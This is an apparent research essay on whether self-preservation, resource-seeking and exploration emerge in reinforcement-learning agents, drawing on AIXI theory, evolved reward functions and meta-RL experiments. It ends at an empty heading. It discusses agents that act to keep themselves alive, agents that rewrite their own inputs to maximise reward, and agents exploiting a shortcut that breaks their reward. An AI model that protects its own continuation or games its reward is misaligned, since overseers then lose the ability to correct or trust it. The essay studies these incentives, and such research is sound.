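| Policy | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0, robot can die | Rewards from −1 to 0, robot cannot die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Drive fast | 4.26 | −0.47 | −5.74 |
| Enter the stairwell | 0 | 0 | −10 |

When the robot can die, the shift reverses the order, and the stairwell becomes the best choice. The robot loses a point for each step it survives, so the shift penalizes policies that keep it alive longer. Careful driving loses 10 points after discounting, fast driving about 4.74, and the stairwell none. The last column describes a robot that cannot die. After a crash it lies at the bottom of the stairs and keeps receiving the lowest reward, which was 0 before the shift and is −1 after it. Every policy then loses one point at every step forever, or 10 points after discounting, so the order stays the same.

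Alexander and Hutter make the same point with slot machines. A player should never leave a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. If the player cannot leave, the choice between these two payout ranges does not affect the best way to play.

If we subtract less than 0.33 from each reward, careful driving is still best. Between 0.33 and 0.9, the robot should drive fast, and above 0.9 it should head for the stairwell. Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as a parameter that sets a universal agent's drive for self-preservation. They tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safety measure, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, but they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk.

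Even maximal diversity of environments does not by itself determine an agent's attitude to survival. AIXI considers every computable environment whether its rewards run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Its attitude depends on how those rewards compare with the value of being dead, which is the same in all of the environments. If rewards can have either sign, the agent should stay alive while it expects a future worth more than 0 and die otherwise, which would be plainly instrumental behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar's ban on negative rewards rules out the cases where stopping early would give the agent more total reward.

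Ordinary training software can have the same effect by accident. Many programs that train agents to imitate demonstrations implicitly value the end of an episode at 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that agents then prolong the episode if rewards are positive and end it as soon as they can if rewards are negative. In its experiments, a standard method with always-negative rewards failed to learn a task that could end in several ways. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a small test for this fault. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards stopping does badly on the first version and well on the second. Similarly, if a thousand training mazes all deduct a point per step, varying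 their layout will not remove the incentive to finish early.

### Is the missing probability really death?

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's actual chance of dying. A program that stops printing output may just have failed as a predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and assigning it the value of the worst possible continuation.

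With rewards from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, so nothing changes. With rewards from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever. This gives the values in the last column of the table, and the robot drives carefully again. The suicidal behaviour therefore depends on how one chooses to interpret the mathematics. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

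An agent with positive rewards will still risk death if the reward for doing so is large enough. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a one-half chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. If the risky action gave more than 3, the agent should take it at every step.

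### What an agent with one life learns about danger

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death, which is 10 per cent per step under one and zero under the other. After it survives 20 steps, its confidence in the dangerous hypothesis falls from 50 to about 11 per cent, even if that hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that the stairwell is fatal, provided it never goes there. Training does not have quite the same problem, because it continues after an episode ends in the agent's death, and the fatal episodes can affect the weights.

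Requiring good performance everywhere can even work against survival. AIXI may stop exploring too soon and never discover the best policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any computable environment, which requires them to keep trying everything. The paper proves that every event therefore either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent, assuming that it can't secure nearly maximal rewards forever. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper counts as incapacitated. Rewards in this proof lie between 0 and 1, so the agent has no incentive to die, but its exploration can still kill it. The guarantee of optimality holds even then, since it only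 requires the agent to do as well as possible from its current situation.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets the opposite result by widening the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The actual rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as some large negative number. Because of this belief, once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it avoids unfamiliar actions, from which it has little to gain and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentor's exploration.

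### Agents with aims other than reward

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares idealised agents modelled on AIXI that differ in what they value. It adds a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. It also lets the environment alter the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. Most of the paper's results are informal arguments, some about special cases.

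An agent that seeks reward will program the box to show it the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. After that it can't increase its reward, but it can lose all of it if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the only alternative code is a "simpleton" program that always receives a reward of 0. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. This result also depends on the reward range. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and destruction counted as 0, the agent could get no more reward from the box than from being destroyed.

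Agents with other aims care about survival to different degrees. One that seeks a particular goal may first look for safety, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box to convince itself that it has reached the goal. An agent that wants to predict its inputs can feed itself a predictable sequence, but then it cannot see danger approaching. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. It still protects its code, since it needs its intelligence to keep learning, but survival alone does not satisfy it. Survival is useful for all these aims, but it becomes an agent's sole concern only when the agent has an unlimited supply of what it values.

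*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that some power-seeking need not be instrumental. It analyses a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI and interprets one term in its formula as a bonus for empowerment, which is roughly the agent's control over what happens to it. The agent therefore prefers situations it can control even before it knows how they will be useful. But in the limit its policy becomes the same as AIXI's, so the bonus matters mainly while the agent is still learning.

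### From the ideal agent to a trained one

AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for small improvements. It also isn't trained; its formula specifies the best action at every step, whereas a trained network does whatever its training reinforced. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that a large network that learns to predict data from very many environments could in principle approach AIXI's method of prediction, and that planning could be added on top. They leave open how far current systems do this. In practice, the network would learn from whichever environments its designers collected, in the proportions they chose.

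AIXI is also outside its environment. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain an accurate model of AIXI. It can predict that its observations will stop at the bottom of the stairwell, but it cannot represent its own reasoning as a process that runs on a machine in the building and that somebody could copy, inspect or edit. Several of the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, such as protecting one's goals from tampering, concern this kind of interference. Ring and Orseau avoided the problem by storing the agent's code inside the environment and having an infinitely fast computer outside it do the reasoning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more general framework, in which an agent can treat itself and other agents like it as parts of the world it predicts.

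## Rewards selected by simulated evolution across many environments

AIXI takes its rewards from its environment, and Hutter left open whether such an agent would need some self-preservation built in. Animals have many built-in drives. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without a reward, and under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. Evolution probably made such activities rewarding because they helped earlier generations reproduce. Researchers have imitated this process in simulation. In one search, each agent receives a reward function at birth and learns from it throughout its life, and the search selects reward functions by how well agents do with them across a distribution of environments. If some means are worth having as goals in themselves, such a search should find them.

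### Two nested searches

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed the method in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues developed it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They define the optimal reward function for a given kind of agent A as

r* = argmax_r E_{μ∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), μ⟩} [F(h)]

Here P is the environment distribution and μ is an environment drawn from it. A(r) is the agent that learns from reward function r, and h is the history of its life in μ. The fitness function F scores that history, for example by counting the meals in it. The two expectations E average the score over environments and over lives, and r* is the reward function with the highest average.

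The outer search compares reward functions by fitness. In the inner search, the agent learns by trying to maximise r in whichever environment it was born into. The agent never learns directly from its fitness score, and it starts life with no skills, so only the reward function passes from one life to the next. The candidates include a *fitness-based reward*, which rewards exactly the events that count towards fitness, so the best candidate can never do worse on average than the fitness-based one. The experiments test whether any other candidate does better.

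In the 2009 paper's first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it has just eaten. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. The best reward function gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. Some other reward functions made quenching thirst so rewarding that the agent ate too rarely.

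Water became a goal in its own right because it was useful in all twelve arrangements of food and water. This goal was convergent across environments, but the experiment provides no evidence about convergence across final goals because it had only one.

### The boxes experiment

The second grid is also 6 × 6, and barriers divide it into four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box for the agent's whole life, which gives six possible environments. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box has a 0.1 chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

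The agent uses Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location. For each reward function, they simulated lives in randomly drawn environments, then compared the functions by the average number of meals the agent ate.

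They ran the search under two conditions. In the *constant* condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes contain food throughout. In the *step* condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food anywhere for the first 10,000. The search selected these rewards:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
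| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

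In both conditions, the best reward function gives the agent a higher reward for opening a box, even if the agent gets nothing to eat. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is still negative, but a hungry agent otherwise gets −0.05 at every step, so opening a box improves its reward by 0.04. During the 10,000 steps without food, the agent learns where the boxes are and how to open them, and it eats at nearly its full rate as soon as food appears. Under the fitness-based reward, a hungry agent gets −0.01 at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer opening boxes until food appears, and it then has to learn to do so from scratch.

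The best reward functions also give a higher reward for a meal when both boxes are open, and the agent learns to run back and forth between them. An open box stays open for ten steps on average and the walk to the other one is usually shorter, so running between them produces more meals than waiting beside one. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box until it closed. As with thirst, some reward functions went too far. Their agents kept both boxes open even more often than agents with the best reward function did, but did not take the time to eat.

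An agent that earns reward by opening empty boxes is pursuing a goal from its own point of view, even though doing so is useless for its fitness for half its life. If the food never came, nothing in the reward function would make the agent stop. By contrast, the influence of a *shaping reward*, a bonus designed to leave the best policy unchanged, fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that here it might fade before the food arrived.

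### What stays constant, including the agent itself

Singh and colleagues propose that selected rewards capture regularities that hold across environments, while learning captures those that hold only within one. In every layout the agent must open a box to eat, so the selected reward function rewards opening them. The boxes' corners vary between layouts, so each agent has to learn where they are. This division is partly by design, since the candidate rewards could not depend on location, but the search could have selected a reward that ignored the boxes.

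The agent's own abilities and limitations also stay constant across environments, and they are the subject of the second experiment in the longer paper. A simulated bird searches for worms on a 3 × 3 grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square, and it does not remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. It plans using a model of the world built as if its current observation were the complete state of the world, so the model predicts food in places where the bird found food before.

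The reward was a weighted sum of two terms. The first was 1 when the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps gives 0.5, and repeating it after a hundred steps gives 0.99. The second term depends on a record inside the agent, so it works the same way wherever the worms are.

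| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating itself | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on doing something different as on eating. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically, and it kept exploring all its life because the next worm was always somewhere else.

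The size of this effect is good evidence that a selected reward can differ greatly from the fitness it serves. It is weaker evidence that a search over all possible rewards would favor exploration, because Singh and colleagues included the term for not repeating actions expecting it to help, and the search only set its weight.

### Why a limited agent does better with a proxy

A *proxy* is a feature that tends to accompany what counts in training but is not itself what counts, as open boxes tend to accompany meals. An agent can get more food by wanting something other than food because its abilities are limited. Suppose a delivery robot plans three steps ahead and the nearest parcel is eight steps away. If only deliveries earn reward, every plan the robot can consider scores zero, so it has no basis for choosing between them. A small reward for entering rooms it has not visited lately lets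 it choose, and sooner or later brings a parcel within range.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. At depth 0 it moved at random, and no reward could help. At depth 8 or more it could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, so the fitness-based reward was already optimal. At depths in between, a reward for not repeating itself helped greatly, and sometimes improved performance as much as planning two steps deeper. When they hid the worm again, the bird with the best proxy got about two-thirds as many worms as an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked.

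A short life is also a limitation. Singh and colleagues note that with enough time in an unchanging world, an agent with a suitable learning algorithm would find the fitness-maximising policy from a simple fitness-based reward. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly concluded that people who fully understood how the world works would do best to want as many descendants as possible, and that wanting food and sex is useful only to people who lack that understanding.

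This is almost the reverse of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. In their account, an agent seeks resources because it is clever enough to see their uses, so the tendency should grow with ability. The proxies in these experiments are most useful to agents that cannot see those uses, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from them. If so, greater ability would strengthen the case for seeking resources and other means to an end, but remove the benefit of having those means built in as goals. It would not by itself remove the goals from an agent that already had them.

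### Wider searches and an unseen task

Trying every reward function is practical only when there are few to try. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming, which breeds small programs over many generations and keeps the ones that do well. Each program computed a reward from the variables it received. On the grid with food and water, the evolved programs beat the best reward from the exhaustive search, and did slightly better still when they could also use the agent's position. Adding two or four variables of random numbers slowed the search relatively little, so it could discard features irrelevant to fitness.

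Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) extended this work in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. They identify three cases where such a search should be most useful: distributions of environments, environments that change during an agent's life, and short lives. W. Langdon, who summarised the paper for a bibliography of genetic programming, describes the gain as statistically significant but apparently slight in unchanging worlds, and larger when the world changed or the agents died young. The argument about limitations would predict this, since an agent in a stable world has time to learn for itself what a proxy would have provided.

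These studies tested each reward in the same kind of world where the search had found it. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a selected reward in a new environment. The agents play small grid games in which they have to find keys and open doors. Each agent has four "needs", for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Each of these events relieves the matching need, which earns the agent a reward. The search set twelve numbers, three for each need, that determined how much the need counted, how far an event relieved it, and whether it built up again. It tested 240 combinations of these numbers on two games.

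The selected reward function rewarded only the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box of each episode, but it could reward new views repeatedly. On a third game that the search had never used, agents with this reward had an average success rate over training of 0.457, compared with 0.004 for agents that received only the game's own reward. But they mastered the game in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents with an earlier hand-designed reward, which specified that only keys and the locked door counted on this game, mastered it in all 20.

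Metoyer then retrained agents with the selected reward on one of the original games, after adding an action that instantly satisfied every need. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved on the same game with no extra reward. The reward stopped guiding agents because, under its formula, an agent that satisfies all its needs on the first step collects nearly all the extra reward the episode can provide, and then earns nothing extra for picking up the key or opening the door. The search did not select against this weakness because none of its environments contained the shortcut.

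### Populations that are born and die

The agents in all these experiments live for a set time and cannot die early. Singh and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward in their boxes experiment does not change the best policy. For agents that can die, adding a constant can change the best policy, as in the example of the robot and the stairwell, so these experiments provide no evidence about self-preservation.

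Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, made survival part of the selection process. Their agents are discs that steer around a flat arena and eat by touching food. Food adds energy, while moving and merely existing use it up. Low energy and old age make death more likely, and high energy makes it more likely that an agent will have a child. The child starts with a share of its parent's energy, a random policy and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function:

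reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × strength of movement

A pair of weights spreads if the agents that have it leave more descendants, without anyone choosing which agents reproduce. The weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. Each of the five runs lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

Food weights became positive in all five runs, and most exceeded 4. If the sign were random, all five weights would be positive only once in 32 times. Movement weights became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two, even though movement costs energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving gets newborns moving before they have found any food. Agents did have little time to learn, since the average one lived for about 6,300 steps and updated its policy every 1,024, or around six times. But the split between runs may also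 be partly due to chance, because weights that mutate in this way drift towards the extremes even without selection.

The results depended heavily on how hard it was to get food. When the same food supply was spread over a smaller arena, agents lived about nineteen times as long, food weights stayed only slightly positive, and movement weights showed no clear tendency. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, movement weights were mostly negative in all five runs. In separate experiments, Kanagawa and Doya added a second food. Weights for a food with a fifth of the normal energy ranged from negative to positive. Weights for a poisonous food, which reduced the agent's energy, were positive in most runs. Selection reliably produced an appetite for the main food, but the other weights were much less consistent.

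### Fear, greed and hoarding

A simulated animal cannot learn from its own death, but selection can still act on that death because dead animals leave no more offspring. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators and new reward weights for being close to a predator or to other prey. A negative weight on predators, which works like an inborn fear, became dominant in three of five runs. In the other two, most prey had a positive weight on predators and had also evolved a strong positive weight on other prey. In one run, a lineage that stayed in groups and a lineage that fled alone coexisted for millions of steps before the one that fled alone became more numerous.

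Predators with larger mouths, which catch prey more easily, produced stronger fear. Reducing the food supply also reduced the number of predators, and fear hardly changed.

In another version, fixed pits replaced the predators. Touching a pit drained 10 units of an agent's energy, a heavy loss, though some agents that foraged well survived touching three or four pits. The weight on pits still became positive in all five runs where the population survived. Much of the food lay around the pits, and agents that went there could eat enough to reproduce, so selection favored taking the risk. The comparison with predators changes several things at once, since pits do not hunt, multiply or always kill. Even so, a hazard that drained energy was not enough to produce avoidance.

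These rewards also contain no general drive to survive, because the reward function had no term for being alive. Selection could use only the features that Kanagawa and Doya had included, so at most it could reward things that tended to prolong life in that particular arena. A prey animal that fears predators would still avoid a predator that had lost its appetite, and would have no inborn reason to avoid a new kind of danger.

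The evidence on resources is just as conditional. Predators needed roughly 250 units of energy before they were likely to reproduce, and each kill brought them 6 to 10, so they had to accumulate energy from dozens of kills. Yet among predators with the largest mouths, the weight on eating mostly became negative. In one run where it was high, these predators died out soon after the prey population collapsed. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept the prey from running out. However, that run is a single case, and the main results exclude populations that died out. With the richest food supply, they cover 5 of 13 runs.

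It is less clear whether evolution would favour hoarding. In both simulations a meal gives the same reward whether the agent is starving or full, so an agent with a positive food weight always has a reason to eat more. But the formula didn't allow for an alternative, such as a reward that falls as energy rises. Metoyer's search did include that kind of alternative, and it selected needs for picking up, dropping and opening things that a single event satisfied for the rest of the episode. Across all the candidates, those whose need for pickups never returned also tended to do better, probably because one key is enough in the two games the search used. A search across games with many locked doors might have selected something closer to hoarding.

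### Selecting a reward and training a policy

Training one network across thousands of environments resembles this outer search in some respects. Both adjust a set of numbers according to average performance over a distribution of environments, so both favour whatever helps in most of them. Meta-RL also has the same two nested loops.

The method of search is not the important difference. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) selected rewards by gradient, as in ordinary network training. Their reward function was a neural network. They calculated how a small change in it would alter the agent's learning, and therefore the task reward the agent collected over its life, then adjusted the network to increase that reward. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) had already used gradients to adjust a reward during an agent's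 life.

Whether a reward or a policy passes from one life to the next matters more. Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of what to strive for and a policy as knowledge of how to behave. A reward affects behaviour slowly because each new agent has to learn from it. But in their experiments, the learned rewards still worked for other kinds of agents and when the effects of actions changed, while transferred policies generalised poorly.

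An evolved agent starts life with no skills, so its ancestors' experience can reach it only through what it finds rewarding. If opening boxes is useful in every environment, the outer search has to make it a goal. A network trained across the same environments keeps its skills from one episode to the next. It can store how to open a box and when doing so leads to food, and leave the boxes alone otherwise. It may even learn to explore without any built-in reward for it. The evolved rewards are therefore good evidence of which means are worth pursuing across a set of environments, but poor evidence that a trained network will value those means for themselves. A network can still end up pursuing a proxy, like the game agents that kept collecting keys they did not need, but a different process would have to cause this.

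## Meta-trained agents that learn to gather information first

Simulated evolution encouraged exploration by building it into the reward, but meta-reinforcement learning can produce exploration without changing the reward. The agent attempts the same task several times in a row, so what it learns early can increase its reward later.

### When information is worth its price

Suppose an agent has to choose between two slot machines. It knows that one pays 0.5 points every time. The other either always pays 1 point or always pays nothing, and the agent thinks the probability that it pays 1 is 0.4. If the agent can play only once, it should choose the known machine, because the unknown one is worth only 0.4 points on average.

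With ten rounds, the agent can test the unknown machine and then decide. With probability 0.4 the machine pays, and the agent stays with it and collects 10 points. With probability 0.6 it pays nothing, and the agent goes back to the known machine for the other nine rounds, which brings 4.5 points. The average is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7

compared with 5 for an agent that never tests. The test costs 0.1 points on average in the first round. In every later round it raises the average from 0.5 to 0.7, because the agent can then use whichever machine is better. Testing is therefore worthwhile as soon as there are two rounds.

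This advantage exists only if the machine stays the same, so that the first result helps predict the next, and the agent remembers that result and gives later rounds enough weight. With only two rounds, the future gain of 0.2 is worth 0.2γ now, which exceeds the immediate loss of 0.1 only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

The calculation is the same whatever the points stand for. An agent that wants parcels delivered has the same reason to run the test as one that wants cubes stacked, so information is a strong candidate for a convergent instrumental goal. But information is useful only if it could change a later choice. If the unknown machine yielded 0.4 at most, no result would make the agent switch to it, so testing it would be a waste however many rounds remained.

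### What meta-training rewards in theory

In meta-RL, the *Bayes-optimal* policy is the one with the highest possible average score across the environment distribution. It uses the training distribution as its initial beliefs about the task and updates them with every observation. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, including any later reward made possible by what the action reveals. AIXI does the same with a distribution over all computable environments. If training succeeded completely, a meta-trained network would do so for the far narrower distribution its designers chose.

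Theorists had already made this argument, and *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 14 tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate the Bayes-optimal policy. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were slot-machine problems with two arms whose average payouts changed from episode to episode. The trained networks' predictions almost exactly matched those of a Bayes-optimal agent, and the networks earned practically the same rewards as that agent on the slot machines.

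Mikulik and colleagues also repeated each training run ten times with different random starting weights. The networks behaved differently early in training but, at least on these small tasks, converged on nearly the same way of gathering and using information.

Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. On slot machines that either pay or don't, a Bayes-optimal player needs to remember only how often each arm has paid and failed to pay. The researchers could translate a trained network's memory into the Bayes-optimal player's memory quite accurately. The reverse translation worked less well, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details, such as the order of the results. On the slot machines, the match between memories is weak evidence of learning, because even untrained networks keep a detailed trace of their inputs. The match in behaviour is much better evidence.

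A Bayes-optimal agent values information only as a means to reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents are neutral towards risk, because only the average total reward counts, and towards ambiguity, because they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. In the example, the agent tests the machine because it has a 0.4 chance of paying and there are nine rounds left to benefit, not because the machine is new. The paper also describes changes to the training procedure that make agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity. How an agent responds to risk and ambiguity therefore depends on how its designers score it as well as on the tasks they give it.

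It does not follow that a network trained to this optimum will treat information as a mere means everywhere. Here are the average scores of three policies in the slot-machine example:

| Policy | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always test first | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Test first only if more rounds follow | 0.5 | 6.7 |

If every training task lasts ten rounds, the last two policies earn the same reward and both are Bayes-optimal, so the reward does not favour either. An agent that always tests would have a learned drive, but nobody would notice until it faced a task with a single round. If training mixed long and short tasks and the agent could see which kind it had, always testing would earn it less reward. Varying task length therefore discourages this drive, but training on a million different machines for ten rounds each would not.

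Mikulik and colleagues add that their result requires a network that can represent the best policy and training that finds it. On harder tasks, either condition may not hold.

### Exploring with no reward for exploring

Designers usually get a learning agent to explore by making some of its actions random or by adding a bonus for novelty. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, left out both and trained agents on a "greedy" objective, which rewards only success at the task. They proposed that agents would still explore under three conditions, which match those in the slot-machine example: the task has to recur, the agent has to remember its earlier attempts, and training has to credit an action for rewards that arrive much later.

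Rentschler and Roberts built the agent by fine-tuning a small language model to read a record of past actions, observations and rewards and estimate the value of each possible next action. One task was a slot machine with three arms, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more the sooner it gets there. The arms or the map stayed the same for a random number of episodes, 30 on average, before new ones replaced them. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent that already knows the best choices gets 1.

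They then shortened the time for which each task stayed the same:

| Average episodes before the task changes | Slot machine | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Cutting the agent's memory had a similar effect. On the slot machine, the agent still scored 0.547 when it could read only the last 64 items of its record, but scored −0.052, no better than chance, when it could read only 32. In Frozen Lake, where each episode takes up more of the record, cutting the limit from 1,024 items to 256 reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

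These results are good evidence that recurrence and memory let agents gain reward by exploring. They are less informative about whether agents stop exploring without them, because Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by the reward it brought. When the arms change after every episode, no strategy can beat chance on average, so an agent that still sampled every arm would score about the same as one that had stopped exploring. A researcher could distinguish the two by moving an agent trained on tasks that recur 30 times to tasks that never recur, then counting how often it tries an unfamiliar arm when a familiar kind gives more reward.

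### Exploration that survives a short horizon

In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so training gave an action no credit for rewards in later episodes. The agent therefore had no incentive to learn anything that would help later. The results surprised them, because although the Frozen Lake score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, the slot machine score hardly changed, and the agent still began by trying different arms.

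Their explanation involves *Thompson sampling*, a standard method of exploration. For each arm, the player draws a random guess from the values that fit the evidence so far, then plays the arm with the highest guess, without calculating the value of information. The guesses for a little-known arm vary widely, so sometimes one of them is the highest and the player tries that arm. As evidence accumulates, the guesses vary less and the player settles on the best arm.

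A network that predicted each arm's exact average reward would not behave like this, but the fine-tuned language model's estimates may shift with the details of the long record it reads, much as if it were drawing them at random. Choosing the arm with the highest estimate would then amount to Thompson sampling. To support this, Rentschler and Roberts ran repeated tests with the same arms but filled the agent's memory with different random histories. The agent's early choices varied from test to test, then became more consistent as it gained experience. On this account, training that looks beyond the current episode still helps in Frozen Lake because the estimates there have to cover many steps ahead, which makes it harder to capture the full range of possible values.

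The researchers call the mechanism an empirical proposal with no established theory behind it. The setup also helped exploration, because the training data came from random play, which tried every arm whether or not it made sense. The agent also began each test with random play in its memory.

If they are right, the reason an agent explores matters a great deal. With the two machines at the start of this section, Thompson sampling would guess 40 per cent of the time that the unknown machine pays, and would test it whenever it made that guess. Over ten rounds it would average 6.4 points, not far below the best possible 6.7. But it would be just as likely to run the test when there was only one round, and would then average 0.46 instead of 0.5. An agent that explores in this way will keep exploring where the information is useless, losing a little reward, until it has seen enough to be sure.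 In a recurring task, it could behave much like an agent that explores because the information will increase its later reward.

### Which attempts count, and what a death can teach

Training does not always produce an agent that seeks information, even when information would increase its reward. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid game called Krazy World. Some squares give a point, some kill the agent, and others supply the energy it needs to move. The colours that mark these squares and the effects of the agent's actions can change from one task to the next, so the agent has to work out both again each time.

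Agents trained with RL², a standard memory-based method, did poorly. Stadie and colleagues saw that an agent would typically find one rewarding square and then stop exploring, although there could be others. They then changed the method to leave the first few episodes of each task out of the score. The new version achieved the best final scores in the game and also solved many more mazes. In the slot-machine example, this would be like not counting the first round. Testing in that round would then not lower the agent's score, so even an agent that gave later rounds very little weight would have a reason to do it.

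The two versions of the method trained agents on the same kinds of tasks, but the agents explored different amounts. Agents can therefore fail to develop a tendency toward a behavior that is useful in every environment if the training procedure does not connect that behavior with the reward it eventually brings.

Krazy World also complicates the idea that trained agents will learn to avoid death. Stadie and colleagues write that an efficient agent should step on a deadly square exactly once and avoid that kind of square afterwards. Death ends the episode, but the agent's memory survives, so it starts the next attempt knowing which colour is fatal. Unlike AIXI, which can never observe its own death, an agent trained this way can die deliberately to gain information. Whether it should depends on how many attempts remain and how much reward it would lose in the current one.

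The published measures of behaviour cover deaths, rewarding squares and the kinds of squares visited, so they do not show whether agents hoarded energy by collecting more than they needed. The game might have revealed this, since an agent that runs out of energy is stuck.

### AdA and the XLand tasks

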